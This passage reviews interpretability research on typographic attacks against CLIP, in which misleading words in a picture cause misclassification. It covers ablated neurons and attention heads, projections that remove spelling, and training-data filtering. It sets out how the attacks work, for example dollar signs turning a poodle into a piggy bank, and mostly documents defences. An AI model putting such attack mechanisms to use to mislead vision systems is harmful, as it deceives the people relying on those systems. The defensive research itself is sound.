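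$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\frac{\lVert E_0-E\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert}} + \overline{\frac{\lVert E_2-E\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert}}\right)$$

where the bars on top mean an average over clean pictures of the neuron's supposed concept, 30 by default. Bocini also reran the last part of the model with λ set to 1 and excluded any picture for which the result differed from the normal output by more than a tiny margin. This ensured that the measured shifts came from the change to the neuron.

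This measure gives the size of the shift but not its direction. For a vector of length one, a shift of 0.05 can raise its cosine with a label by up to about 0.05. At CLIP's usual scale, that is enough to turn an even choice between two labels into a confident answer. A shift of the same size at right angles to both labels would barely affect the choice. Bocini altered the pictures with noise, mosaics and small adversarial changes, but did not test whether switching off a neuron stops a typographic attack.

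The thesis gives a reason not to infer a neuron's effect from its responses. All ten neurons separated pictures of their concept from other pictures almost perfectly, and their scores were too similar to rank them. Differences appeared only when Bocini combined these scores with measures of causal effect, stability under changes to the picture and agreement with human viewers.

Researchers have stopped attacks by changing neurons in vision transformers, but these were not concept neurons. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified neurons that produce unusually large values at a few positions and moved those values to the patches that contained writing, which in effect masked the text inside the model. Attacks succeeded 50.5 percent of the time on unmodified CLIP and 7.6 percent when the writing was masked in the picture itself. Changing about 0.02 percent of the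 neurons worked about as well. This confirms that the attack depends on information from the patches with text, but doesn't show that it passes through a neuron for the written concept.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to testing concepts. It used an extra network to rewrite CLIP's activations as a larger set of features, and reported that adjusting some of these features defended better against typographic attacks than earlier methods did. In the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of the features could be used to steer the model. Each feature usually combines many neurons, so the result doesn't show what switching off a single neuron would do.

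### Rival explanations

If shared neurons cause the attack, as Goh and colleagues proposed, then switching off the finance neuron should stop dollar signs from making CLIP mistake the poodle for a piggy bank. It should also make CLIP worse at recognising real piggy banks, because the same neuron contributes to both answers. In the last convolutional layer, it would be hard to remove the influence of the writing without harming object recognition.

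CLIP may instead process writing and objects separately and combine the results only near the end. Switching off the parts that process writing would then stop the attack and leave object recognition mostly intact. *Dyslexify* (2025) and Liu and colleagues both weakened attacks on vision transformers by intervening on selected attention heads, so this possibility is worth taking seriously for those models.

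In *clip enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan looked for late combination in RN50, a smaller convolutional CLIP model. Each block of a ResNet adds newly computed values to a copy of its input, so for each unit they could compare the value the last block added with the value it copied. One unit in the last layer responded to the word "you" and to bloody wounds. The copied part responded to "you", and the added part responded mainly to wounds. Hough and colleagues suggested that a Trump unit might similarly combine a detector for the name with a detector for the face.

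However, such units were uncommon. For about 86 percent of the units in the last layer, the copied input supplied more than 90 percent of the activation. Hough and colleagues concluded that late combination was "the exception, not the rule", though they weren't sure their method was reliable, because they measured the shares on computer-generated images, not photographs. If they are right, most of RN50's units combine text and image before the last block, if they combine them at all. Their comparison doesn't rule out that separate units for text and objects affect the answer through the attention layer that follows.

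The information may also be spread over many units, none of which matters much alone. OpenAI suspected something like this for San Francisco, which CLIP could recognise without a San Francisco neuron. If the information is spread out this way, switching off neuron 1330, the finance neuron, would barely reduce the number of successful attacks. To prevent them, an experimenter would have to remove a pattern of activation across the layer. The finance neuron would still respond to both piggy banks and dollar signs, but it would be one of many units that do so to varying degrees.

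Different attacks may also work in different ways. Dollar signs could produce the label "piggy bank" mainly through a shared neuron, while the written word "iPod" could produce its label mostly by directly matching the typed name. An ablation experiment on one of these attacks wouldn't show how the other works.

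## Later experiments on how CLIP reads

Several groups have removed much of CLIP's ability to read and measured how well it still recognised objects. Object recognition should also get worse if the attack works through neurons that respond to both writing and objects, but it should stay mostly intact if CLIP processes the two separately.

### Matching photographs with pictures of words

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested how closely the image encoder links a written word to the thing it names, without using the text encoder. For each class, they made a picture of its name on a white background, then checked which of these pictures the image encoder placed closest to each photograph. For a photograph of a playground, the correct match was the picture of the word "playground".

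The model, a ViT-B/32, correctly classified 10.6 percent of ImageNet photographs among 1,000 classes and 15.6 percent of Places365 photographs among 365 kinds of place. Guessing would give about 0.1 and 0.3 percent, so the encoder does link written words with things, as it would if it contained multimodal neurons. But the link is much weaker than the one between photographs and typed labels, which gave 56.7 and 37.3 percent. CLIP may also have matched a few photographs by their lettering alone, because some places have their name on a sign.

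The researchers then tested whether CLIP can read only words it has learned. They made pictures of 20,000 English words and of 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters. CLIP had to match each picture to the correct typed string among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76.4 percent of the real words and 61.8 percent of the random strings. Neurons for concepts can't explain the result for random strings, because the strings have no meaning and were almost certainly not in CLIP's training data. The encoder must also represent the letters themselves. The gap of about 15 points suggests that familiar words are easier for CLIP to read, either because of their meaning or just because they appeared in its training data.

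### Separating spelling from objects

In this model, an image vector has 512 entries. Materzyńska and colleagues looked for one part of the vector that carries spelling and another that carries everything else. They multiplied each vector by a matrix W, which turns it into a shorter one, and trained two versions of W on ImageNet photographs with and without added words. Half of the added words were random strings. The version they called "forget to spell" minimises

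$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{objects}} - L_{\text{words}} + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

L_objects is small when a photograph, the same photograph with a word on it, and the typed class name all end up close together. L_words is small when a written word ends up close to the same word typed, so subtracting it pushes the two apart. The last term, weighted by γ, keeps the rows of W at right angles to each other and of length one, so that W can select directions in CLIP's vector without stretching them. A second version, "learn to spell", swaps the signs of the first two terms.

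"Learn to spell" worked best with 64 entries, and "forget to spell" with 256. In the results below, the model chose among 1,000 class names or about 20,000 typed strings.

| Test | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Photograph with added writing to class name | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Picture of a real word to typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
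| Picture of a random string to typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Photograph with a real word to typed word | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.2% |

"Forget to spell" lost nearly all of CLIP's ability to read but kept most of its ability to name objects. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 6 points. Without the term that keeps the rows of W at right angles to each other, that accuracy fell to 12.9 percent.

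To test the result on real attacks, the researchers photographed 20 objects with eight misleading labels, 180 pictures in all. CLIP identified the object correctly in 89 of them, and the "forget to spell" projection in 139. The projection was trained only on photographs with text added by a program, so it hadn't just memorised what a paper note looks like. Because it can't add information that CLIP's vector lacks, the vector must still have contained enough information to identify the object in at least 50 of the photographs that CLIP got wrong. This agrees with Rohin Shah's suggestion that CLIP represents both the apple and the note.

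The researchers also used the projections to guide an image generator, which repeatedly adjusted a picture to bring its vector closer to that of a typed word. With ordinary CLIP, the generator often drew the letters of the word as well as the thing it named. The share of pictures in which a text-recognition program found the target word was about 25 percentage points higher with "learn to spell" than with ordinary CLIP, and about 55 points higher than with "forget to spell". The pictures from "forget to spell" still showed what many of the words meant. Some had a text-like texture, but its shapes looked less like Latin letters.

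These results favour separate processing over shared neurons as the main cause of the attack. If the word on a note worked mainly by exciting neurons for the thing it names, removing the spelling should have left much of the attack in place. But the evidence comes from the image encoder's final vector, so it doesn't show where in the network the separation arises. Shared neurons could also be responsible for the weak match between photographs and pictures of words.

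In 2022, Yoann Lemesle and colleagues tested whether CLIP shows an effect known from cognitive science. People are slower to name a picture when it has a different word written on it, and how much the word interferes depends on how its meaning relates to the picture. Materzyńska and colleagues summarise the result as showing that vision and language do not appear to share a representation of meaning in CLIP. This too counts against shared concept neurons as the main explanation.

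### Which attention heads read

A vision transformer builds up its final class token by addition, which makes it possible to ask what each part contributed. If h_0 is the class token at the start, then at the end it is

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} H_{i,\ell} + \sum_{\ell} M_{\ell}$$

where H_{i,ℓ} is what head i in layer ℓ adds and M_ℓ is what that layer's neurons add. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this property in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, a companion to their 2024 study of single neurons. Liu and colleagues describe how they searched for short texts that together accounted for as much as possible of the variation in each head's output. Some of the late heads turned out to be concerned with letters. This was an early sign that reading might be the job of particular heads, but a description of a head's output doesn't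 show how much the head matters in an attack.

*Dyslexify* tested that directly. It is a later version of *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, with larger reported gains. The researchers studied five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and used a program to write a wrong class name at a random place on each. For every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written class name.

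The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe's accuracy stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and ended above 99 percent in all five models. Attention raised the accuracy of both probes, whereas the neurons in each layer tended to lower it. The researchers therefore looked among the attention heads for the source of the information about the written word.

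The probes show when information about the word reaches the class token, but not when the network first processes the letters, because that information could stay at the text's positions for several layers before an attention head moves it. The probes also had to distinguish only 100 class names, which they could do from the shapes of the words, so 99 percent accuracy isn't evidence that the class token contains their meanings.

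To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. They then scored each head by how much of its attention went to the text:

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x}\frac{\text{attention to patches with text in picture } x}{\text{attention to all patches in picture } x}$$

The numerator and denominator both exclude the class token's attention to itself. In ViT-B, most heads did not attend preferentially to the text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers with these heads.

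The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6, paid more attention to the patches when a picture contained text, including text the researchers hadn't added. It divided the unaltered ImageNet pictures into two groups, and the group with higher attention contained watermarks and copyright notices. If we pick one picture with added text and one without, the head's attention is higher for the first about 89 percent of the time. That is probably an underestimate of how well it detects writing, since some of the pictures without added text had watermarks.

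### Removing the reading heads

The researchers next ranked the heads by this score and removed them one at a time, starting with the highest. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left its effect on the other positions unchanged. They kept a head out only if this raised accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped when accuracy on unaltered pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when removing ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

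For comparison, they had a separate program find the text in each attacked picture and blur it before CLIP saw the picture.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked, original model | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred | Unaltered, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4%, 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8%, 79.5% |
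| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7%, 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2%, 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1%, 84.7% |

Removing at most 10.1 percent of the heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 16.7 to 22.1 points. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than one point, except in ViT-B, where it rose slightly. The loss was small partly because the method was set to stop at a one-point loss, so the gain on attacked pictures is more informative. On other unaltered pictures, which were not used to choose the heads, the largest losses were 1.2 points on types of food and 1.7 on types of aircraft, both in ViT-L.

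The blurred pictures give a rough idea of how much of the damage came from reading the text rather than from the text covering part of the object. Removing eight heads from ViT-B achieved about 92 percent of the improvement that blurring did, while removing 29 heads from ViT-G achieved only about 67 percent. So in some models, a good deal of the text's effect on the answer comes through other parts of the model, perhaps heads that the procedure left in place.

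The change also worked against handwritten attacks. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, the gains in accuracy ranged from 9.4 points in ViT-G to 31.1 points in ViT-B. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, written labels lowered accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and removing the reading heads raised it to 81.4 percent.

As expected, the altered models were worse at reading. The researchers tested them on close-up photographs of single words, with a short list of candidates for each. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent, but ViT-H's fell only from 63.5 to 51.3 percent. ViT-H still read about four fifths as many words as before, even though it had become much harder to attack, so the removed heads are not the only part of it involved in reading. A model may need only a weak signal to read a word that appears alone in a picture, since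 no object competes with it.

### Turning the heads down

Removing a head is a crude change, because it deletes everything the head does. In a finer test, *Dyslexify* keeps the heads but controls how much they take in from the picture. In each layer, a head divides its attention between the class token itself and the patches. If A* lists its attention to the patches, the researchers replaced the head's whole pattern with

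$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\;\alpha,\;\; A^{*}\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\;\right]$$

The researchers set the first entry, the attention to the class token, to a chosen value α between 0 and 1. They divide the remaining 1 − α among the patches in the same proportions as before, and ‖A*‖ is the patches' original total attention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the class token, 0.45 to a patch with a word on it and 0.15 to a patch showing a dog. Setting α to 0.8 leaves 0.2 for the two patches, so the word gets 0.15 and the dog 0.05. With α at 1, the patches get no attention. With α at 0, the word's share rises from 0.45 to 0.75.

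A larger α therefore means less reading. Raising α in the selected heads made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the equation and the written results both match the direction described here. A graded effect in both directions is better evidence of a cause than a single improvement after removing some heads. The heads appear to put their attention on the class token when there is nothing to read.

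The researchers also compared their method with Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), which leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra word-like vector to put before each label in the text encoder. On ViT-L, this raised accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs from 50.6 to 82.8 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for removing heads. Removing heads did better on the two other handwritten collections. Since Defense-Prefix doesn't alter the image vectors, its success is further evidence that they still contain information about the object. Changing the text input is sometimes enough to recover that information, as Nabeshima's reworded labels had suggested.

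### Lexical and semantic heads

A head can attend to a word without passing it on, since it might be using the text patch for some other purpose. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, therefore examined both where each head attends and what it sends to the class token. They had trained sparse networks to break each head's output into features, and used two scores to sort the heads.

The first, the clarity score, comes from earlier work by Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues. For each feature, it takes the pictures that activate the feature most and averages the cosine similarity between every pair. Pictures of mallards score high because CLIP represents them similarly, while pictures that share only some lettering tend to score low.

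The second score measures how much a feature depends on the text in the picture. Let a_j be the attention a head gives to position j, and g_j how strongly the content there supports the feature. The feature's strength is then b = Σ a_j g_j. If the head's raw relevance score for position j, before softmax, rises slightly, b changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

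A patch's value is positive only where g, its content's support for the feature, exceeds b, the attention-weighted average. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch with g = 4 and a dog patch with g = 0. Then b is 2, and multiplying each patch's difference from b by its attention weight of 0.5 gives +1 for the text and −1 for the dog. The researchers keep the positive values, average them separately over the text and over the rest of the picture, and divide the text average by the sum of the two. A result near 1 means that the feature depends on writing.

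They applied both scores to heads in the last fifth of the layers in five OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The two scores tended to pick out the same heads, even though one compares whole pictures and the other traces a feature to particular patches. They called heads that mainly carry information about writing lexical and those that mainly carry information about objects semantic. They then set α to 1 in the lexical heads, so those heads took in nothing from the patches. The averages for the five models were as follows.

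| Heads switched to α = 1 | Unaltered pictures | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | ImageNet pictures with realistic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Chosen by clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Chosen by text share | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |

RTA-100 contains 1,000 attack pictures. For the last column, the researchers used an image-editing model to add neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of text to ImageNet pictures.

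The largest gain was 46.9 percentage points, for ViT-H/14 on Materzyńska's photographs, from 39.4 to 86.2 percent after rounding. Because there are so few photographs, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 39 to 54 points. The researchers report a loss of at most 1 percent on unaltered pictures, which is true of the averages, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points when they chose heads by clarity score. They reduced this loss to 0.4 points by silencing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This version protected less well against attacks, and average accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs fell from 82.4 to 76.8 percent.

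Removing any group of late heads might change CLIP's answers, so the study included a control. For each model, the researchers silenced 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity score. Average accuracy on pictures with added text changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, and average accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Silencing the chosen heads raised accuracy on pictures with text by 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best random set in every model. In ViT-bigG/14, however, the margin was only 0.2 points, and the chosen heads stood out more for preserving object recognition than for stopping the attack.

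### Letters or meanings

To help determine what the lexical heads detect, Liu and colleagues replaced the words in their scoring pictures with jumbled shapes made from letters and ranked the heads again. The new ranking was almost the same as the original in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The method therefore finds heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable.

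In ViT-B/16, even a ranking of heads based on blank or solid-coloured borders predicted quite well which heads mattered in attacks, so some of its "lexical" heads may respond to the edges of a picture generally. In ViT-H/14, non-text borders predicted this much less well than writing did, so "lexical" describes its heads better.

The heads must still pass on something about which word they have found. Otherwise, the word "goose" on a picture of a cat could confuse CLIP but wouldn't make it answer "goose". The team found direct evidence of this in another test, where they added words from a set of 100 to the pictures and looked at the features that responded to text. For 69 percent of these features in one late layer of ViT-B/16, at least half of the ten pictures that activated the feature most strongly had the same word on them. So the features can be quite selective about words, even if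 the heads that contain them respond to any kind of writing.

This fits Materzyńska's result with random strings. CLIP seems to have components that record the letters or the whole word, and recording them doesn't require a link to the thing the word names. That link could form later in the image encoder, or only when CLIP compares the image vector with a typed label. The attacks with "$$$" and "meow", which also fooled linear probes, suggest that at least part of the link forms inside the image encoder.

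### A second study from Virginia

The same six researchers had already described another way to find the reading heads, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. That paper uses the same five models, a very similar text score and the same change to the heads' attention. To find the heads, however, the researchers draw random directions in each head's output, 16 for every dimension, and measure how much each direction depends on the text in the picture, instead of training a sparse network. Neither paper cites the other. Because the two studies overlap, their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

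The random directions worked about as well as the trained features. Average accuracy rose to 71.7 percent on RTA-100 and 78.7 percent on Materzyńska's photographs, and fell by about half a point on unaltered pictures. The search used 1,280 pictures and took less than a minute per model. Such a simple search can find the heads, which suggests that the difference between them is large and isn't produced by the sparse network.

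The study also reports how often CLIP answered with the word in the picture, which is a more direct measure of the attack than accuracy. For ViT-H/14 on Materzyńska's photographs, that rate fell from 53.3 to 17.2 percent. On RTA-100, silencing only four heads in this model raised accuracy from 53.4 to 66.5 percent, silencing 15 raised it to 76.3 percent, and silencing 24 brought no further gain.

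The size of the 46.9-point gain depends partly on how the researchers ran the test. Before any change, ViT-H/14 scored 39.4 percent on Materzyńska's photographs in one study and 46.1 percent in the other. The scores after the change were closer, at 86.2 and 82.2 percent.

Silencing the lexical heads had only a small effect in chatbots. The researchers silenced them in the encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 and asked multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by about one to two points in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed in InternVL3.5. Liu and colleagues found that in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, silencing random heads helped about as much, except on the hardest questions. Information about the writing may still reach a chatbot's language model because the model receives all the patch vectors.

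### Features that combine several heads

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate writing from objects, and most researchers have trained them on the output of a whole layer. Sonia Joseph and colleagues did so in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, as did Dreyer and colleagues in *From What to How* (2025). The features that Joseph's team adjusted to weaken attacks must carry some of the writing's influence, but the result doesn't show which heads produce those features. Liu and colleagues judged the protection Joseph's team reported to be similar to that of Defense-Prefix, though they couldn't run the method because of problems with code availability.

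The Virginia researchers also trained networks of the same total size on all of a layer's heads together. These networks reconstructed the activations better than the ones with a separate encoder for each head, and were about as good at ranking the heads by their dependence on text. Their features drew on many heads. On average, the strongest head supplied 10 to 14 percent of a feature's input, not much above the 6 to 8 percent expected by chance.

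Using a separate encoder for each head limits what the split into lexical and semantic heads can show, because no feature can combine the word "spider" from one head with the sight of a spider from another. If CLIP has such features, the method would split each into a lexical feature and a semantic one. The heads do differ, since silencing some of them stops attacks while silencing others mostly does harm. But examining heads one at a time can't rule out units that combine them.

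### Where writing and objects could meet

The experiments on vision transformers suggest that CLIP processes writing and objects through partly separate routes. Eight heads out of 144 accounted for most of an attack but weren't needed to recognise the objects, which would be hard to explain if the routes were fully shared. The routes aren't fully separate either, given that ViT-H kept much of its ability to read and ViT-bigG/14 lost some of its object recognition in one version of the test.

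These results are compatible with multimodal neurons further along. The heads in a layer add information to the class token, and neurons then process the result. A late neuron could receive the word "spider" from a lexical head and visual information about a spider from a semantic one, and respond to both. If an experimenter silenced the lexical head, the neuron would stop responding to the word but still respond to a photograph of a spider. CLIP would then resist the attack and still recognise spiders, which is what the experiments found.

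Writing and objects have fewer separate routes of this kind in RN50x4, because both pass through the same series of convolutional filters before reaching the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied. Some of these filters could specialise in letters and others in objects, but we can't tell from the head experiments whether they do. Hough and colleagues found that late combination is rare in RN50, so the two architectures may combine writing and objects at different stages.

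None of these studies reports recording a transformer's late neurons with its reading heads on and then off, which would be a good way to look for the missing step. Researchers could show the model photographs, drawings and pictures of words in both conditions. A neuron that responded to both spiders and the word "spider" with the heads on, but only to spiders with them off, would be a point where the two routes meet.

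## Why training on captioned web images teaches a model to read

CLIP learns to read because reading helps it pick the right caption out of a large batch, even though its training includes no explicit labels for the text in a picture. Suppose a batch contains 40 book covers. A model that recognises only that they are books must guess among 40 captions, so each cover adds log 40, or about 3.7, to the image half of the loss. If the captions give the titles and the model can read enough of each cover to be 90 percent sure of the match, the loss per cover falls to about 0.1.

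OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, but LAION-2B shows how common it is for captions to repeat words visible in the image. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion of its images and found writing in 54.6 percent. In about 61 percent of the images with writing, or a third of the whole dataset, at least one word also appeared in the caption. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as over 90 percent, but its own counts work out to 61.) For example, the words "Be Mine" are visible in an image captioned "Be Mine Wall Clock".

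On average, 15.4 percent of a caption's words also appeared in the picture. Counting near matches raises the figure to 30.5 percent, which allows for the program's spelling mistakes but may also include some false matches.

To see how much CLIP relies on these words, Lin and colleagues painted them out and used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to measure how well the pictures still matched their captions.

| Picture | Mean cosine similarity with caption |
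|---|---|
| Unaltered, with text | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Control: areas chosen from another picture's text painted out | 0.334 |

The difference from the control is about 0.035. With a scale of 100, a drop of that size makes the right caption about 32 times less probable relative to any caption whose score stays the same.

Captions may repeat the text in their images less often in data that CLIP did not help to select. LAION kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above 0.28, which favours captions that repeat the text. CC12M was built with rules instead of CLIP scores. Its images contain writing 37.1 percent of the time, and only 6.2 percent of caption words match that writing exactly. Some overlap is therefore normal on the web, and filtering with CLIP probably adds to it.

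Reading may be hard to learn, even though it is useful. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found that the ability to read appears abruptly after a long period of training, whereas a model's grasp of general content improves gradually from the start. The ability to match images with rendered text developed even more slowly. Early in training, a model can probably improve by learning to tell books from dogs, and reading probably helps only once it has to tell one book from another.

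### Changing what the captions repeat

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch on different selections from LAION-2B. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on three million pairs.

| Training pairs | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in the pictures | 22.8% |
| Text in every picture, but no words shared with the caption | 19.3% |
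| At least 30% of caption words in the picture | 3.1% |
| All caption words in the picture | 1.2% |

Text in the pictures did little harm as long as the captions didn't repeat it. When the captions did repeat it, the model learned very little about objects, presumably because it could match many pictures to their captions by the shared words alone.

Training on pictures that contain text also made the models better at reading. A ResNet-50 trained only on such pictures from CC12M gave a mean similarity of 0.220 between a picture of a word and the same word typed, compared with 0.121 for one trained on pictures without text. But more overlap between the caption and the text in the picture did not always improve reading. The researchers suspect this is because captions that appear entirely in the picture tend to be short.

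The effect was similar in BLIP, another model that learns from captioned pictures. Training on pictures with text instead of pictures without it raised BLIP's accuracy on questions about writing from 13.7 to 19.1 percent, but lowered its accuracy on general questions from 71.2 to 68.9 percent.

The researchers then removed every LAION-2B image in which their program had found text, applied further quality filters, and trained a model on the remaining 107 million pairs. This model's mean similarity between pictures of words and typed words was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It classified 52.6 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 63.3 percent for OpenAI's model, which was trained on nearly four times as many pairs.

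A model that scores low on this reading test may still be fooled by misleading notes. OpenAI's model scored lower than OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B, which scored 0.368, yet Westerhoff and colleagues found OpenAI's models easier to fool than models trained on LAION-2B. Similarity scores from different models may also not be directly comparable.

In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried a less drastic filter. They first sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand. In 20.7 percent, only the writing in the picture related to the caption, and in another 19.1 percent, both the writing and the rest of the picture did. Discarding every picture with text would therefore lose many useful ones.

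Their method has three steps:

1. A program finds the text in each picture and covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
2. A trained CLIP model measures how well the covered picture matches the original caption.
3. The researchers discard the half of the pairs with the lowest scores and train on the original, uncovered versions of the rest.

With a starting pool of 64 million pairs, the method raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 percent. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores instead lowered accuracy from 26.3 to 25.7 percent. In the 500 hand-sorted pairs, the method removed 95 of the 103 pictures in which only the text matched the caption, but also 76 of the 234 pictures with relevant visual content and no text.

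Maini and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the filter by adding artificial examples to a training set of 180,000 image-caption pairs. Pictures that matched their captions only through added text reduced accuracy about as much as mislabelled pictures. Pictures that showed the object and had the caption written on them helped about as much as pictures without text.

The last result makes sense if the aim is to recognise objects, but it may not help against typographic attacks. A picture of a wine bottle with the word "wine" on its label could teach a model to associate the word with the object. The filter kept 46 of the 96 such pictures, so a model trained on the filtered data might still misclassify an object that has a misleading note on it.

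Neither team attacked its models with misleading words. The most direct evidence for CLIP is still the comparison by Westerhoff and colleagues, who found that a model trained on data filtered by CLIP score was easier to fool than one trained on unfiltered data. The two training sets differed in more than caption overlap, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not isolate the cause.

### Inverse grounding

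Caption overlap explains why CLIP can read, but not why it responds to the written word "meow" with the label "Siamese cat". Goh and colleagues attributed the abstract topics in the image encoder to the requirement that CLIP's two encoders produce matching vectors. Either the text encoder has to lose the topics that language models normally learn, or the image encoder has to develop its own version of them. Many researchers hope to "ground" language models by training them on pictures as well as text. Goh and colleagues called the opposite effect, in which a vision model becomes more abstract through its connection to language, "inverse grounding".

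"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" points out that captions often depend on cultural knowledge. Someone who captions a photograph taken at a stadium has to recognise the sport and may need to know the players. A model that detects only grass and people can't match the photograph with such a caption.

The activations for pictures of words behave somewhat like the vectors that language models use for words. Taking the activations for "King", subtracting those for "Man" and adding those for "Woman" sometimes gave a result close to "Queen", once the researchers excluded neurons that respond mainly to spelling. The image encoder also picked up prejudices. The activations for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with those for "Muslims", higher than for any other word that didn't contain "terror". The two words look nothing alike, so the similarity must reflect an association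 from the training data.

Suppose one training picture shows a pizza with no writing, and another shows a menu with the word "pizza" on it. If both captions mention pizza, training moves the vectors for both pictures towards similar text vectors. The text encoder can also place related words near each other, so a picture of the word "meow" may end up near the label "Siamese cat" even if no caption contained both.

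However, two pictures can match the same label without being close to each other. For pictures u and v and a label t, all we know from the two matches is that

$$\text{angle}(u,v)\le \text{angle}(u,t)+\text{angle}(v,t)$$

Matching images and captions in LAION-2B have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. Two pictures that both match a label this well could be up to about 145 degrees apart. This helps explain why Materzyńska and colleagues found a much weaker link between photographs and pictures of words than between photographs and typed labels.

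A shared text vector can explain zero-shot attacks, but not why attacks with the word "meow" also succeed against linear probes. Those attacks depend on features in the image encoder that the word and the animal share. Inverse grounding makes such features plausible, because a single feature for a topic could represent both, although the training objective doesn't require it.

These shared features seem to depend more on learning from captions than on the contrastive objective. Goh and colleagues also examined an early version of CLIP that had learned to generate captions instead of choosing among them, and they thought its features "seem pretty similar". They gave no figures and reported no attacks on that version.

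### A classifier that learned ten written names

Hernandez and colleagues showed in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) that a much simpler model than CLIP can also learn to follow writing, although Goh and colleagues had claimed that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons.

In one experiment, a ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, was trained on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each. Half the pictures had the correct class name written in the top left corner. The model learned from class labels, without captions. It then classified 58.8 percent of pictures correctly when they had a randomly chosen class name written on them, usually the wrong one, compared with 69.9 percent of pictures without misleading text.

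To find the units responsible, Hernandez and colleagues used a program that takes the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and describes in words what they have in common. For 300 of the 1,024 units they examined, the description contained "text", "word" or "letter". Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, or about 44 percent of the accuracy the model had lost. Removing units chosen without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point.

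They used the misleading pictures to decide how many units to remove, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would in practice. Without that information, the gain was 3.1 points. The ablation still shows that units that respond to text contribute to the error, and this kind of ablation is missing for RN50x4.

The claim by Goh and colleagues is probably too strong if taken literally. The ResNet18 could have learned each written name as a pattern in the corner that predicts a class, without any unit that responds to both the name and the object. The study doesn't report whether such units existed, so it doesn't rule them out.

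But CLIP does much more than learn ten patterns. There is no reason to expect this classifier to respond to a synonym or connect "$$$" with piggy banks, so the claim may still hold for attacks that depend on what the text means.

### Models that learn from pictures alone

Some newer image encoders learn without captions or class labels. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. A masked autoencoder, or MAE, learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The only text either one receives is the writing in its training images.

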